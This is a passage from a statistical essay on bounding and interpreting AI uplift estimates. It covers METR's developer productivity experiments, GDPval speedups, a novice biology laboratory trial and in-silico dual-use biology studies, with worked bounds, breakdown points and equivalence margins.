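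The second task also depends more heavily on monotonicity. Even without that assumption, the submission counts for the first task imply that at least 67 of every 97 pairs (69%) would have produced a document under either condition. For the second task, the guaranteed minimum is only 16 of 194 people (8%), so bounds without monotonicity would be nearly useless.

### METR's late-2025 experiment

METR's second experiment had several kinds of missing data. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider its results unreliable. In the experiment, 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The estimated speedup was 18% for returning developers, with an interval of −38% to +9% for the change in completion time, and 4% for new developers, with an interval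 of −15% to +9%.

By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out coding tasks with little supervision. METR describes five resulting problems:

- *Missing developers.* More people refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.
- *Withheld tasks.* Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed had kept some tasks out of the experiment. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.
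- *Unfinished tasks.* Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR forbade AI. One finished none of those tasks.
- *Unreliable times.* Developers often did unrelated work while an agent was running. Someone who spends 10 minutes writing instructions, 40 minutes on something else and 10 minutes checking the result could honestly report 20 minutes or 60.
- *Different work.* With agents, some developers chose different kinds of tasks, wrote more tests or documentation, or produced code of different quality.

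METR had already randomized the unfinished tasks, so trimming bounds could deal with them, provided that allowing AI never made a developer less likely to finish. The timing problem needs a lower and an upper figure for each affected task. The withheld tasks and missing developers are harder to deal with because they were never randomized.

METR expects the true speedup to be larger than its estimate, but notes that the withheld tasks and missing developers seem to be a minority, which limits the bias.

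In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate the missing speedup. TFD pooled all the developers in METR's public data and estimated a speedup of 6%. The estimate was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest. In a model that let the effect vary by developer, the largest estimated individual speedup was 25%.

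TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing and that both resembled the high end of the data. It added the gap between 5% and 12% for the missing tasks, used the 25% developer to stand in for the missing developers, and averaged everything to get a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose inputs that favored large speedups, including the one-hour cutoff, and says the result isn't a best guess. The result isn't a bound either, because the tasks that developers withheld could have larger savings than any in the data, as the 2-hour and 20-hour example suggests.

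### A bound for the withheld tasks

Nobody appears to have published a bound for METR's withheld tasks, but a simple one takes only two unknowns. Let *m* be the withheld tasks' share of the hours that all the work would take without AI. Let *r* be the time the withheld tasks take with AI, divided by the time they take without it. The submitted tasks have a ratio of 0.94, from TFD's 6% speedup. The ratio for all the work is then

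(1 − *m*) × 0.94 + *m* × *r*

Suppose the withheld tasks account for 30% of the hours. If AI does them in a tenth of the time, as in the developer's example, the overall ratio is 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.688, a saving of about 31%. If AI doesn't speed them up at all, the ratio is 0.958, a saving of about 4%. The table gives the overall change in time for other values:

| Withheld share of hours (*m*) | AI takes a tenth of the time (*r* = 0.1) | Half the time (*r* = 0.5) | The same time (*r* = 1) |
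|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −14% | −10% | −5% |
| 30% | −31% | −19% | −4% |
| 50% | −48% | −28% | −3% |

The survey figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, so it is not an estimate of *m*. If all developers worked equal hours and 40% of them each withheld a quarter of their hours, *m* would be only 10%.

By the same formula, for AI to halve the total time, the withheld tasks would need to make up at least 47% of the hours even if AI did them instantly, and 52% if it took a tenth of the time. Many people believe the effect is about that large. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times in March 2025. Value and time are different measures, and METR gives reasons to think the estimates were too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived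 and measured productivity, gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup.

The upper limit of *r* = 1 is an assumption too. Developers withheld these tasks because they expected AI to help, but developers in the early-2025 trial also expected a speedup and got a slowdown. With *m* at 30%, AI would have to make the withheld tasks take 14% longer to cancel the whole saving. The value at which a conclusion stops holding is called its *breakdown point*. AI tools had improved a lot by late 2025, so a 14% slowdown on tasks where developers expected AI to help seems unlikely, but the experiment can't exclude it.

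This calculation treats an estimate based on log time as a ratio of average hours, and the two can differ. For the returning developers, Lijo found a saving of 18% with the log-time regression and 25% with a model of average hours. The calculation also leaves out the missing developers, whom AI may help most.

Sampling error widens the range further. TFD gives no interval for the 6% speedup, but the interval for new developers, −15% to +9%, is a rough guide. Using those limits, with *m* at 30% and *r* between 0.1 and 1, the overall result ranges from a saving of about 38% to a slowdown of about 6%.

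A better design can avoid the problem by assigning tasks instead of letting developers choose them. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant the same task, speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model. Participants had eight hours of active time and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing. But the baseline is now an older model, so the result can't be compared directly with the 6%.

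### On how many tasks did AI help?

Even if every developer had submitted and finished every task, METR would have only one completion time for each, either with AI or without it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that every randomized experiment has this gap. It doesn't affect the average in each arm, but the share of tasks on which AI saved time depends on how each task's time with AI compares with its time without.

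Suppose half of all tasks take 1 hour without AI and the other half take 3. With AI, half take 2 hours and half take 4. AI adds an hour on average. It may add an hour to every task, and so help on none. Or it may turn the 1-hour tasks into 4-hour ones and the 3-hour tasks into 2-hour ones, and so help on half. A trial would produce the same data in both cases.

*Makarov bounds*, from a 1981 result by G. D. Makarov, give the lowest and highest possible share for any two sets of times. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of AI tasks finished within time *t*, and *G*(*t*) the share of non-AI tasks:

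- lowest share helped: the largest value of *F*(*t*) − *G*(*t*) at any *t*, or zero if it is never positive
- highest share helped: 1 minus the largest value of *G*(*t*) − *F*(*t*) at any *t*, or 1 if it is never positive

If 40% of tasks take less than an hour with AI and only 30% do without it, then at least 10% of tasks must take less than an hour with AI and an hour or more without it. This gives a lower bound on the share of tasks that AI speeds up. The same argument gives a minimum share of tasks that AI slows down, and subtracting that share from 100% gives the upper bound.

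Lijo gets the range of 3% to 82% for METR's early-2025 data by dividing each task's time by its forecast and then applying these formulas. The upper figure implies that, at some multiple of the forecast, the share of tasks finished was about 18 percentage points higher without AI than with it. A 19% average slowdown is therefore compatible with AI having helped on most tasks. Using the forecasts more fully could narrow the range.

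A manager who wants to allow AI only where it helps may not be able to learn the exact effect of that policy from a randomized trial. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* explains that randomized data can show what happens when everyone with the same recorded traits gets the same treatment, but can only bound the results of a policy that treats such people differently. For example, a trial could show that AI speeds up short tasks on average, but not exactly what would happen if developers chose which short tasks to use it on.

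### Bounding the speedup in GDPval

Bounds are also useful when researchers calculate a speedup from a model of the work instead of running a trial. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its benchmark of economically valuable professional tasks, it said that frontier models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts, a figure that counts only the time the model takes. The GDPval paper estimated a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 when an expert reviews each draft and redoes the task if the draft isn't good enough.

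Lijo replaced the assumption about redoing the work with a range. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to write one. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time, so Lijo assumes that at most 61% of drafts fail. With one draft per task, the speedup is at least

404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × *R*)

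where *R* is the average time needed to repair a failed draft. If every failure means starting again, *R* is 404 minutes and the speedup is 1.12 times. If repairs take no time, it is 3.56 times. The data don't include repair times, so the answer could be anywhere in between.

The formula also gives breakdown points, the average repair times at which a given speedup disappears. With 61% of drafts failing, AI would double an expert's speed only if the average repair took less than about 145 minutes, or 36% of the time needed to redo the task. It would save no time if the average repair took 476 minutes, which is longer than doing the task from scratch. Repairs could take that long if experts kept trying to fix bad drafts they should have thrown away, so the lower bound of 1.12 also depends on the assumption that the average repair takes no longer than redoing the task.

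A newer model would not increase the maximum speedup much. Even perfect, instant drafts would give a speedup of only 404/109, or 3.7 times, unless experts also reviewed them faster. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error, so it leaves out the consequences of any they miss.

### Bounds inside a multiverse

Bounds are easy to combine with multiverse analysis. For each specification, the analyst calculates an identified set instead of a single estimate and plots it as a bar on the specification curve.

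In the invented trial with 200 programmers, suppose three graders judge whether each program works, and the analyst could justify either of two ways of settling disagreements. The first row repeats the earlier figures:

| How the graders settle disagreements | AI arm | Control arm | People who stayed | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 54 of 90 pass | 40 of 80 pass | +10 points | −6 to +24 |
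| Discussion until all agree | 60 of 90 pass | 38 of 80 pass | +19 points | +2 to +32 |

An ordinary specification curve would show two positive estimates. The bounds establish the sign of the effect only under the second rule, and only if sampling error is ignored.

Breakdown points make the first row more informative. If none of the ten people who left the AI arm would have passed, AI helps only if 54 is greater than 40 + 20*q*, where *q* is the share of the 20 control dropouts who would have passed. So *q* must be below 70%. Readers can judge whether 70% of the dropouts might have passed, given that half of the people who stayed in the control arm did. Under the second rule, no value of *q* can reverse the sign of the effect.

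Bounds from different methods should appear on the same curve only if they describe the effect for the same people. Worst-case bounds cover everyone randomized, while trimming bounds cover only people whose outcomes would be observed in either arm, so the two can differ without either being wrong. The analyst should also extend the ends of each bar to include sampling error, as Farach and colleagues did.

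Bars can also show which kind of uncertainty matters most. If the tasks that METR's returning developers withheld made up 30% of the hours, the overall saving would be between 13% and 40% with the log-time estimate and between 18% and 45% with the average-hours estimate, using the same limits for *r* as before (0.1 and 1). Changing the estimator moves each end by about 5 points, while not knowing how much AI would have helped on the withheld tasks leaves a range of 27 points. Timing even a modest random sample of those tasks would therefore narrow the answer more than adding specifications would.

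Breakdown points also work for problems other than missing data. In the Gap experiment, all the control pairs worked in the morning and all the treatment pairs in the afternoon, so tiredness might explain the treatment pairs' lower scores. Farach and colleagues calculated that tiredness would have to lower scores by 0.81 standard deviations to explain the whole difference on the first task. The largest time-of-day effects they found in the psychology literature were 0.20 to 0.30.

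A breakdown point can depend on further assumptions, though. The AI grader tended to give longer documents higher scores, and the control pairs wrote more. Farach and colleagues calculated how strong unmeasured influences would have to be, relative to document length, to explain the rest of the difference. Under the usual assumption about how much of the variation in scores a complete model could explain, they would have to be 3.67 times as strong. Under the most cautious assumption, they would have to be only 0.65 times as strong, and influences of that size are much easier to imagine.

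## Worked example: a biology laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest published laboratory trial of AI uplift in biology. The trial had 153 novices and found no significant effect on its main outcome. A null result needs a different kind of multiverse analysis because noisy specifications produce fewer significant results, which weakens a claim that AI helps but can make a claim that it doesn't help look stronger.

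### The trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. They then worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The 76 people in the control arm could search the internet, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or use AI. The 77 people in the AI arm had the same resources plus the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

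The trial had five tasks, starting with a pipetting warm-up and ending with measuring RNA. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Together, they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. The staff assessed the samples without knowing which arm each came from.

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. The estimand was the difference between the arms in the share of all randomized participants who did so within the eight weeks.

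Active Site preregistered the trial and later registered a detailed analysis plan, before unblinding, which is when the analysts learn who was in which arm. The team replaced the preregistered z-test with Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when successes are rare. It also lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little starting material for the original to be realistic. Earlier, it had eased the pipetting standard for moving on to later tasks and lowered the amount of DNA required in the cloning task. All of these changes came before unblinding, so the team couldn't have chosen them to favor one arm. A full multiverse analysis could still include the original pass mark as an alternative.

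### Results by outcome and analysis set

The table shows the main results as a small multiverse. The p-values come from one-sided tests of whether AI helped.

| Outcome | Analysis set | AI arm | Control arm | Difference in points (95% interval) | p | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Full | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.759 | Preregistered, primary |
| All three core tasks | Per-protocol | 6.3% | 7.8% | −1.6 (−11.5 to 8.2) | 0.754 | Planned, supporting |
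| Cell culture | Full | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 | Planned, secondary |
| Cell culture | Per-protocol | 79.7% | 62.5% | 17.2 (1.5 to 31.8) | 0.025 | Planned, supporting |
| Molecular cloning | Full | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 | Planned, secondary |
| Virus production | Full | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 | Planned, secondary |
| RNA measurement | Full | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 | Planned, secondary |
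| Cell culture milestone | Full | 75.3% | 64.5% | 10.9 (−4 to 25) | 0.099 | Preregistered, partial |
| Cloning milestone | Full | 28.6% | 23.7% | 4.9 (−9 to 19) | 0.307 | Preregistered, partial |
| Virus milestone | Full | 13.0% | 13.2% | −0.2 (−11 to 11) | 0.607 | Preregistered, partial |
| RNA milestone | Full | 18.2% | 9.2% | 9.0 (−2 to 20) | 0.084 | Preregistered, partial |

These rows have different estimands, so their median would mean little. The choice of outcome affects the estimates more than the choice of analysis set. Switching between the full and per-protocol sets changes the estimates by less than four points, while the estimates for the primary outcome and cell culture differ by about 15 points.

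The milestones were supposed to capture partial progress, but in the AI arm only 10 people reached the virus production milestone, while 14 completed the task. The two criteria measure different properties of the sample, so passing one doesn't require passing the other. The AI arm leads by 6.3 points on completion but trails by 0.2 points on the milestone.

### Progress through the steps

In an exploratory analysis, Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The AI arm had more completions on 21 of the steps, all but the final step of cloning. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the figure as 16 of 17 steps.

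Either count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because people who reach a late step have also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist through the rest of the task. An ordinal regression handles this better because it uses only the furthest step each person reached in each task. Under that model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

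The result for a step also depends on how researchers code it. In the AI arm, 60 people ordered materials for cloning, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as ordering the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) checked the participants' notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. They found that many people had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones. Judged by what they used in their last attempt, only 33 people had chosen correctly, and 29 of those had also picked a suitable method.

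Twelve people in the AI arm completed the cloning task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so poor manual skill may explain fewer of the failures than it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the low uplift to wrong advice from the models. These counts cover only the AI arm, so they don't provide a new estimate of uplift.

### The pooled estimate

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted Bayesian models that combine all five tasks. Their preferred model allows for differences in skill between participants and lets each task borrow information from the others. It gives two estimates of the *risk ratio*, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without:

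- For completing all three core tasks, the ratio is 1.32, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35.
- For a "typical" task of this kind, including tasks that weren't in the trial, it is 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The raw ratio for the core tasks is 0.79, an apparent disadvantage for the AI arm, while the model's estimate of 1.42 indicates an advantage. The estimate is higher because the AI arm did better on four of the five tasks and the model gives that evidence considerable weight, which is reasonable if AI's effects on the tasks are related. But the 1.42 is a post-hoc result and measures something different from the primary outcome.

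The team also fitted three other models. All four gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed more on individual tasks. The team chose among them by how well each predicted held-out data. The two models that included participants' skill did about equally well, and much better than the two that didn't.

Skill clearly matters in the data. If success on one core task were unrelated to success on the others, the control arm's rates would multiply to about 1.2%, or one person out of 76. In fact, five people completed all three. (Part of the overlap was built into the design, since participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.)

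### Full set or per-protocol set?

The cell-culture result is statistically significant in the per-protocol set and just misses significance in the full set. The choice of test matters as much as the choice of analysis set. This table shows the results of Fisher's exact test and the z-test on the same counts. Only the one-sided Fisher values are published, and the others are calculated here.

| Test | Full set, one-sided | Full set, two-sided | Per-protocol, one-sided | Per-protocol, two-sided |
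|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 0.059 | about 0.10 | 0.025 | about 0.05 |
| z-test | 0.042 | 0.084 | 0.016 | 0.032 |

The full-set result would therefore have been significant under the z-test that the team originally preregistered, but only without a continuity correction. With the correction, which many statistics packages apply by default, the p-value is 0.059. The eight p-values correspond to only two estimates, 13.6 and 17.2 points, and both favor AI.

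The team didn't adjust for testing several tasks, arguing that each one measures a distinct skill. A simple correction for the four main tasks would multiply the per-protocol p-value by four, raising it from 0.025 to 0.10.

A smaller p-value is not a reason to prefer the per-protocol set, which contains the 128 people, 64 in each arm, who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Attendance came after random assignment, so AI access could have affected who stayed and biased the comparison in either direction.

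Attendance was nearly equal, at 83% in the AI arm and 84% in the control arm. Trimming bounds, which assume that AI access changed attendance in only one direction, put the effect between 16.4 and 17.7 points for people who would have stayed regardless of which arm they were assigned to.

### Bounding the dropouts' results

The published percentages make it possible to recover the counts behind the cell-culture result:

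| | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in the full set | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 |
| Successes in the per-protocol set | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 |
| Successes outside the per-protocol set | 2 of 13 | 2 of 12 |
| Unresolved | 11 | 10 |

The counts reproduce the published differences and risk ratios. Participants who left early or missed sessions were not automatically counted as failing the task, since two of them in each arm had succeeded.

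Suppose nobody knows how the 11 in the AI arm and the 10 in the control arm would have done with full attendance. In the worst case for AI, none of the 11 would have succeeded and all of the 10 would have. The success rates would then be 53/77 with AI and 52/76 without it, a difference of 0.4 points. In the best case, all of the 11 and none of the 10 would have succeeded, giving rates of 64/77 and 42/76, a difference of 27.9 points.

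So no pattern of results among the dropouts could make the control arm's success rate higher than the treatment arm's. But this range doesn't account for chance in the random assignment. Adding an approximate 95% margin of error to each end widens it to about −14 to +42 points.

These bounds apply to a hypothetical trial in which all 153 people attended to the end. They may be wider than necessary, because some of the 21 may have attended most sessions and failed repeatedly. The full-set analysis instead estimates success within eight weeks among everyone offered AI or the internet alone. It has no missing results, because anyone who left without succeeding counts as not having succeeded.

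Hong and colleagues handled dropouts differently in a planned exploratory analysis of time to success. They counted each dropout's time only until that person left, which assumes that dropouts would otherwise have progressed like the participants who stayed. On this measure, the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02).

### When one or two successes change the result

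Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The next table shows how the result would change if one or two of those successes had been in the other arm.

| Successes (AI, control) | Risk ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 7 | 0.28 | −6.6 |
| 3, 6 | 0.49 | −4.0 |
| **4, 5 (actual)** | **0.79** | **−1.4** |
| 5, 4 | 1.23 | +1.2 |
| 6, 3 | 1.97 | +3.8 |

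Moving two successes from the AI group to the control group would make AI appear to cut the success rate by 72%, while moving two the other way would make it appear to nearly double the rate. In the cell-culture data, the same changes would shift the risk ratio only from 1.25 to 1.14 or 1.36.

The difference in points shifts by about 5 points in both cases. It's the ratio that is unstable, because it divides by a small number. A rough formula for the standard error of the logarithm of a risk ratio is

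√(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₀)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of successes with and without AI, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the sizes of the arms. When successes are rare, 1/*a* and 1/*b* dominate. The standard error is about 0.65 for the full sequence and 0.13 for cell culture. A 95% interval therefore extends by a factor of about 3.6 in each direction for the sequence but only 1.3 for cell culture. The team's more accurate method gives an interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the sequence.

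The trial had little chance of finding a moderate effect on its primary outcome. It produced nine successes in total, and the AI arm would have needed at least eight of them for a significant result. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have produced about 45 successes. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control arm's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

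### Three claims about a null result

People can describe the primary outcome in three ways that sound alike but make different claims:

- *No significant uplift* means that the test didn't reject the hypothesis of no benefit. This is true, with a p-value of 0.759.
- *No uplift* means that AI made no difference, or made things worse. The trial doesn't establish this, because the interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points.
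- *No large uplift* means that any benefit is smaller than a stated amount. Whether the trial supports this depends on the amount and on the scale.

To test the last claim, the analyst needs an *equivalence margin*, the smallest effect that would matter. A full equivalence test checks whether the effect lies between the margin and its negative, but for a safety claim only the upper limit matters. If the whole interval lies below the margin, the data rule out an uplift that large.

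The analyst should set the margin before seeing the results. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to test whether AI helps, so a margin has to come from elsewhere. A member of the study team, writing for METR (2026), gives 15 percentage points as an example of the larger uplift a future trial might find.

Forecasts are another source. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it, which also implies an uplift of 15 percentage points.

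The table compares several possible margins with the published 95% intervals for the full set, whose upper limits are 6.9 points and a ratio of 2.62.

| Source of the margin | Success rates | Margin in points | Ruled out? | Margin as a ratio | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's sample-size plan | 18.8% to 40.4% | 21.6 | Yes | 2.1 | No |
| A fivefold increase, as in a scenario for forecasters | 5% to 25% | 20 | Yes | 5.0 | Yes |
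| All forecasters | 12% to 27% | 15 | Yes | 2.25 | No |
| Virology experts | 30% to 40% | 10 | Yes | 1.3 | No |
| Superforecasters | 8% to 16% | 8 | Yes | 2.0 | No |
| Doubling the control arm's actual rate | 6.6% to 13.2% | 6.6 | No | 2.0 | No |

"No large uplift" is therefore well supported if "large" means 10 or 15 percentage points, but not if it means doubling the success rate. The two scales give different answers because novices succeeded much less often than most forecasters expected, and doubling a 6.6% base rate adds only 6.6 points.

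A one-sided test at the 5% level is slightly less strict than these intervals, with upper limits of about 5.4 points and a ratio of 2.2. It rules out every margin in the table when stated in points, but it does not rule out a doubling.

The better scale depends on how someone will use the result. Percentage points show how many more people out of a hundred would succeed in the trial's conditions. But real attempts might succeed far less often than tasks in a well-equipped laboratory. If AI doubled a very low success rate, it would add almost nothing in percentage points but still double the expected number of successes. A ratio is more useful in that case, but it is much harder to estimate. If AI had no effect and 6.6% of people succeeded, a trial would need roughly 365 people per arm, almost five times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

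### A multiverse for a null claim

The share of specifications with no significant effect is a poor measure of support for a null claim. An analyst could raise it by using a noisier outcome, a smaller subgroup or a less sensitive test. A better procedure uses the margin:

1. Fix the estimand, the margin and the list of specifications.
2. For each specification, record the upper limit of the interval.
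3. Claim that any uplift is smaller than the margin only if every upper limit is below it.

With this rule, noisy specifications make the claim harder to support. The rule also needs no correction for multiple tests. If the true uplift is as large as the margin, the analyst can wrongly make the claim only if every specification, including the best one, misses that uplift.

For the full sequence, the published upper limits are 6.9 points in the full set and 8.2 in the per-protocol set. A simpler textbook formula for the interval lowers them to 6.1 and 7.3. All four are below 10 points, so the conclusion holds at that margin. At 8 points, the superforecasters' figure, it depends on the analysis set. (Strictly, the two sets have different estimands, so each needs its own list.)

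Dropouts could matter more here than these limits suggest. The per-protocol set excludes 13 people in the AI arm and 12 in the control arm, none of whom completed the sequence. The difference between the arms would be 15.5 points if all 13 would have completed it with full attendance and none of the 12 would have. This is very unlikely, because only 4 of the other 64 people in the AI arm completed it.

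With a margin of 15 points, the full-set intervals rule out a large uplift for cloning and RNA measurement but not for virus production or cell culture. The interval for cell culture includes both zero and 28 points, so it doesn't justify a claim of no uplift, or even of no large uplift.

### How the team and others read the result

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models didn't substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work but were associated with a modest benefit. Active Site says the data give "some confidence" that there was no large effect, but warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. It uses the pooled model's interval for the core tasks as the plausible range for the average novice, which is 0.69 to 2.4 times the success rate without AI. That range includes a doubling, so the summary's "no large effect" is safest to read as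 a statement about the difference in percentage points.

The result mildly reassured forecasters. Parry and colleagues report that 26 of the 65 who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak after learning the result, while 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In a hypothetical scenario where a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%.

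The study team also thinks the trial might understate what AI can do. The member writing for METR notes that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well, and that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although images might have helped with troubleshooting. But people who uploaded more images weren't more likely to succeed at cell culture, and the evidence that heavier users did better was weak. These comparisons aren't randomized, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

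The trial also used models from summer 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handle poorly written prompts better, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Reanalyzing the 2025 outcomes cannot test this, because the model version is part of the estimand.

Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that an AI safety evaluation can produce a valid result that doesn't support a broader claim. This applies to the trial, which provided the laboratory and equipment and had participants do the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. A real attempt would lack some of that help, but it could last longer than eight weeks and involve people who can ask others for advice.

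Some critics argue that novices are the wrong population to test. People with some training know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so a model may help them cause harm well before it can help a beginner. Past attackers have also included trained scientists. On this view, a safety threshold based on novices' success would trigger a warning too late.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts, so a small uplift across the larger group could add more risk than a large uplift across the smaller one, even if each novice is much less likely to succeed. This argument depends on how many people in each group would want to cause harm and how likely they would be to succeed, neither of which the trial measured.

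The team doesn't claim to have covered experts. The METR post calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now, though it acknowledges that experts are harder to recruit and that success at novel research is harder to define. Experts also differ widely in skill, which would make a comparison between two small groups very noisy. One possible remedy is a crossover trial, in which each expert serves as their own control by doing one task with AI and a matched task without it, in random order.

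## Comparing dangerous-capability studies that use different baselines and scores

Active Site compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Other dangerous-capability studies compare AI users with experts, with users of an older model, or with the model working alone. They also score different things, from multiple-choice answers to written plans. Readers can't rank "4.16 times more accurate" against "no significant uplift" without knowing the baseline and scale used for each.

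### One score, three baselines

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks related to biosecurity. Nobody did any laboratory work. The AI arm could use several leading models of mid-2025, while the control arm could search the web with AI summaries switched off. The novices came from two cohorts:

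- Ten people, mostly from non-scientific fields, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it.
- Another 47 people had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single coding task.

The AI arm did better on seven of the eight sets. On one of them, a test of practical knowledge about working with pathogens, the AI arm scored 41.3%. The table compares that score with three baselines.

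| Baseline | Baseline score | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 10.4% | 3.97 | +30.9 |
| Experts with the internet only | 31.0% | 1.33 | +10.3 |
| Models alone, on average | 41.1% | 1.00 | +0.2 |

All three comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. The internet-only baseline shows what AI adds for a novice. The expert baseline shows whether a novice with AI can substitute for an expert, and the model-only baseline shows whether the novice contributes anything.

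The expert comparison is the least fair of the three. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices could take up to an hour and a half. The novices' lead is also uncertain. The study planned for two novices per question on this 40-question test. If one of each pair had AI, the AI arm's score has a standard error of about 8 points, before accounting for the same few people answering many questions. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but on a molecular biology test they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%.

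On that molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of the novices with AI. The gap was similar on another set, where a model alone scored 60.5% and the novices with AI scored 42.2%. A novice who had copied the right model's answers would have done much better, though novices could not have known in advance which model to copy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants used the models poorly. If so, the measured uplift partly reflects people's habits in 2025, and the same models could produce more uplift for practiced users. On a set of short-answer questions from many fields, however, the novices with AI outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%.

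A model-only score is not an uplift estimate, because it doesn't measure how much better people do with the model than without it. In cybersecurity, developers often report only the model's own results. For example, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the document that gives the model's test results, that the model solved 82% of a set of hacking challenges on the first try. That figure could support a claim about what the model can do by itself, but not about uplift.

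### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices had an adjusted accuracy of about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so the AI arm was about 3.4 times as accurate. The headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) uses odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct answer in each arm. Those odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5/95.

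If the control arm's accuracy is held at 5%, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with AI, a gain of 7 to 22 percentage points. The result is still clearly positive, and it doesn't seem to depend on the marking scheme. On the three sets where participants had to pick every correct statement, the AI arm also did better when the researchers gave partial credit.

The small number of participants is a bigger concern. Under the study's planned allocation, ten people supplied nearly 400 answers to the written and multiple-choice questions. As with METR's 16 developers, more answers from the same ten people are little help in estimating how much other novices would gain. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which could have made the AI more useful to them than to a typical novice.

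The AI arm had no advantage on only one set, a long virology task, where it scored 53.4% and the control arm scored 58.2%. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, so the baseline was the internet plus that paper rather than the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of what AI could have contributed.

### Two early null results

OpenAI and RAND published the best-known early trials in 2024, and neither found statistically significant uplift.

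OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Graders scored their written answers out of 10. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41.

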